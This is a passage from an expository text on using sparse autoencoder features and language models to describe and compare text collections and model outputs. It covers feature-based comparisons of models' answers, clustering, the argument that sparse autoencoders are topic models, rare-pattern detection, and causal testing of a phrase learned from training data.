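In this example, Llama does worse overall on questions with code. But among short questions it does slightly better on those with code, and the same is true among long ones. Llama does worse overall on questions with code because it struggles with long questions, and most questions with code are long. The method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* could control for length, but only if the researcher thought of length and measured it.

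### Sparse autoencoders

Newer comparisons of models often use sparse autoencoders, the small networks that HypotheSAEs trains on text embeddings. Researchers first became interested in them as a way to study what happens inside a language model. The model represents each token as a long vector, and the individual numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning. For a vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

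$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the $W$ and $b$ values so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$ while most entries of $a$ are zero. Each entry of $a$ is a feature, and there are more features than numbers in $x$. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

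In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoder features to describe collections of text. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record how strongly the text activates each of about 61,500 features. A language model wrote a label for each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. To compare two collections, they count how many texts in each activate a feature and list the features with the largest differences. A language model then rewrites the list as at most ten descriptions, and another checks each description against the texts.

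The table shows some of the differences they found between models' answers, in percentage points.

| Answers compared | Description | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, against nine other models | Invites interaction | +46 |
| | Clarifies ambiguities | +20 |
| LLaVA-Next, against Vicuna-7B, the model it came from | Contains stray words such as "nobody" | +8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the message that it is being evaluated, against no message | Structured thinking | +19 |
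| | Formal definitions in an academic tone | +18 |

A developer can learn more from these descriptions than from predicates about the questions, because these describe the answers themselves. The features come from Llama as it processes text written by Grok or Gemini, so the descriptions still don't cover the inner workings of those two models.

Asking a language model directly is sometimes more accurate than using features. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on collections with known differences, using the surface similarity score. For film genres, the features' labels scored 0.75 and GPT-5's description scored 0.90. For answers rewritten in different tones, the features' labels scored 0.80 and GPT-5's description scored 0.78. Features have a clearer advantage when comparing many models, where more of the features' descriptions passed the check. Using language models alone also cost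 two to eight times as much.

### Clustering by selected features

A user can also cluster texts by only the features that matter for a particular question. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, using the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". They compared the result with clusters from ordinary embeddings and from Instructor, the embedding model that takes written instructions.

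As a test of the descriptions, a language model assigned each solution to a cluster using only those descriptions. The table gives the share of solutions that the model assigned to their original cluster, for the three clusters shown from each method.

| Method | What the clusters were about | Share put back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Time and distance, money, counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
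| Instructor | Time, money, counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Selected features | "First" and "then", "so" and "since", direct calculation | 75%, 55%, 73% |

Only the selected features grouped the solutions by how they were written. Even when instructed to cluster by reasoning style, Instructor grouped them by subject, as it had in Wang and colleagues' tests on language and style. The descriptions of the feature-based clusters are harder to apply, perhaps because a solution can easily contain both "then" and "so". A user interested in reasoning would probably still choose these clusters.

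Features can capture what a text does as well as what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the search using features returned a text that repeated itself, while the search using ordinary embeddings returned one that discussed such loops.

### Why features resemble topics

Girrbach and Akata argue that a sparse autoencoder is itself a kind of topic model. They start with a story like LDA's, but one that produces a document's embedding instead of its words:

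1. Draw the document's mix of topics.
2. Draw the number of contributions to the embedding.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic from the mix, a direction near that topic's usual direction, and a strength.
4. Add up all the contributions, plus some random noise.

Working backwards from an embedding $D$ means finding the topic strengths that most probably produced it. The argument makes three assumptions:

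- There are very many contributions, and each is very small.
- All contributions from the same topic point in exactly the same direction.
- Given the document's mix, the total strengths of the topics are independent of one another.

With suitable prior distributions for the total strength and the mix, the most probable strengths $a$ are the ones that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D-Wa\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k a_k,\qquad a_k\ge 0$$

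Here the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\beta$ comes from the prior on the total strength. This is also the training objective of a common type of sparse autoencoder. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps the features' total activity low.

The match is close but not exact. One step of the derivation requires $\kappa$, a measure of the topics' overall activity, to be large, but a later step sets it to 1. Independence is also doubtful for real features, since a text that activates a feature for tennis will usually activate one for sport.

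If the argument is right, a feature is better understood as a theme that combines with others than as a switch that controls the model. Girrbach and Akata think this helps explain why attempts to steer models with single features have often had disappointing results. But a shared training objective is not evidence of how a language model uses a feature when it writes an answer.

For comparison with other topic models, the method learns a distribution over words for each feature and merges similar features until the desired number of topics remains. It was tested against eight neural topic models on five text collections. Phi-4, a language model, looked for the word that didn't belong in a group of six and rated how related each topic's top words were on a scale from 0 to 100.

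| | Intruders found, 50 topics | Intruders found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 54% | 40% | 77 | 71 |
| Best of the eight others | 45% | 32% | 70 | 60 |

Guessing would find 17% of the intruders, so the new topics are clearly more coherent than the others. It is less certain that they fit the documents. Phi-4 judged that only 38% of the topics the model assigned were relevant to the document, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. The comparison did not include LDA, which did at least as well as newer models with the human readers in ProxAnn. Girrbach and Akata left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic.

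### Words or sentences for a feature

Word distributions let researchers apply the usual scores for topic models, but these distributions describe some features poorly. The feature for repetitive loops responds to repetition of any text, so no list of words could describe it. Girrbach and Akata mention a related problem with images, where some features are hard to put into words and end up described by common words instead.

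Sentences can express such things, but they aren't always more informative, as Zheng and colleagues' test on US bills showed.

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, has the best results for written descriptions of features. It produced about twice as many descriptions that held up in new texts as BERTopic did. One likely reason is that Movva and colleagues test several descriptions of each feature and keep the most accurate, while Jiang and colleagues start with one label per feature and rewrite only the labels that matter for the analysis.

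In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to explain why sparse autoencoders do well in such work but poorly elsewhere. They argue that the strength of sparse autoencoders is listing concepts that nobody thought to look for. Other methods are often better when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

### A test with rare patterns

Jiang and colleagues measured how well two methods find rare combinations of features in a set of texts. They added ten artificial texts with such combinations to 990 ordinary ones. The combinations were Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative views on economics in an academic tone.

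Jiang and colleagues' program looked for pairs of features that often occur together but have labels with different meanings, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". It recovered all the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time. When the researchers shuffled the texts, the language model's answers changed, even with the setting that makes its output least random.

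This is direct evidence that a language model can miss a rare pattern in texts it has just read. The result for features is encouraging, but 61,500 features form about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and a person still has to look through the top ones and decide which are interesting. The planted combinations were also odd enough to stand out, whereas a user misusing a chatbot might try to look ordinary.

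### Testing for a cause

Zhong and colleagues warn that their predicates reflect correlations, not causes. An experiment can sometimes provide evidence of a cause. In the Gemini comparison, for instance, the questions were the same and the only difference was whether a message was included, so the message probably caused the more formal answers. But this doesn't show that the mention of evaluation mattered, because any message might have had a similar effect.

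One of Movva and colleagues' collections has a similar limit. It contains pairs of headlines that a news website showed to readers at random for the same article. Headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that put a question to the reader got fewer. Because of the randomization, these differences must come from the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so surprise may not be what attracted readers. Testing this would require pairs that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

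Jiang and colleagues investigated a correlation they found in 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the model that wrote them had been instructed to include.

The pattern was in the data, but Tulu 3 might not have learned it. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts that varied five properties, such as whether a problem has several parts or involves a character. Tulu 3 did use the sentence, most often when a problem had both of these properties. It also used the sentence for some programming questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never did.

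The experiment shows which prompts trigger the sentence, and the comparison with Llama suggests that the training data is the likely source. Confirming this would require removing the sentence from the data and retraining the model. Finding the mechanism would require examining and changing Tulu 3's own activations, because the features that revealed the pattern belong to a different model.
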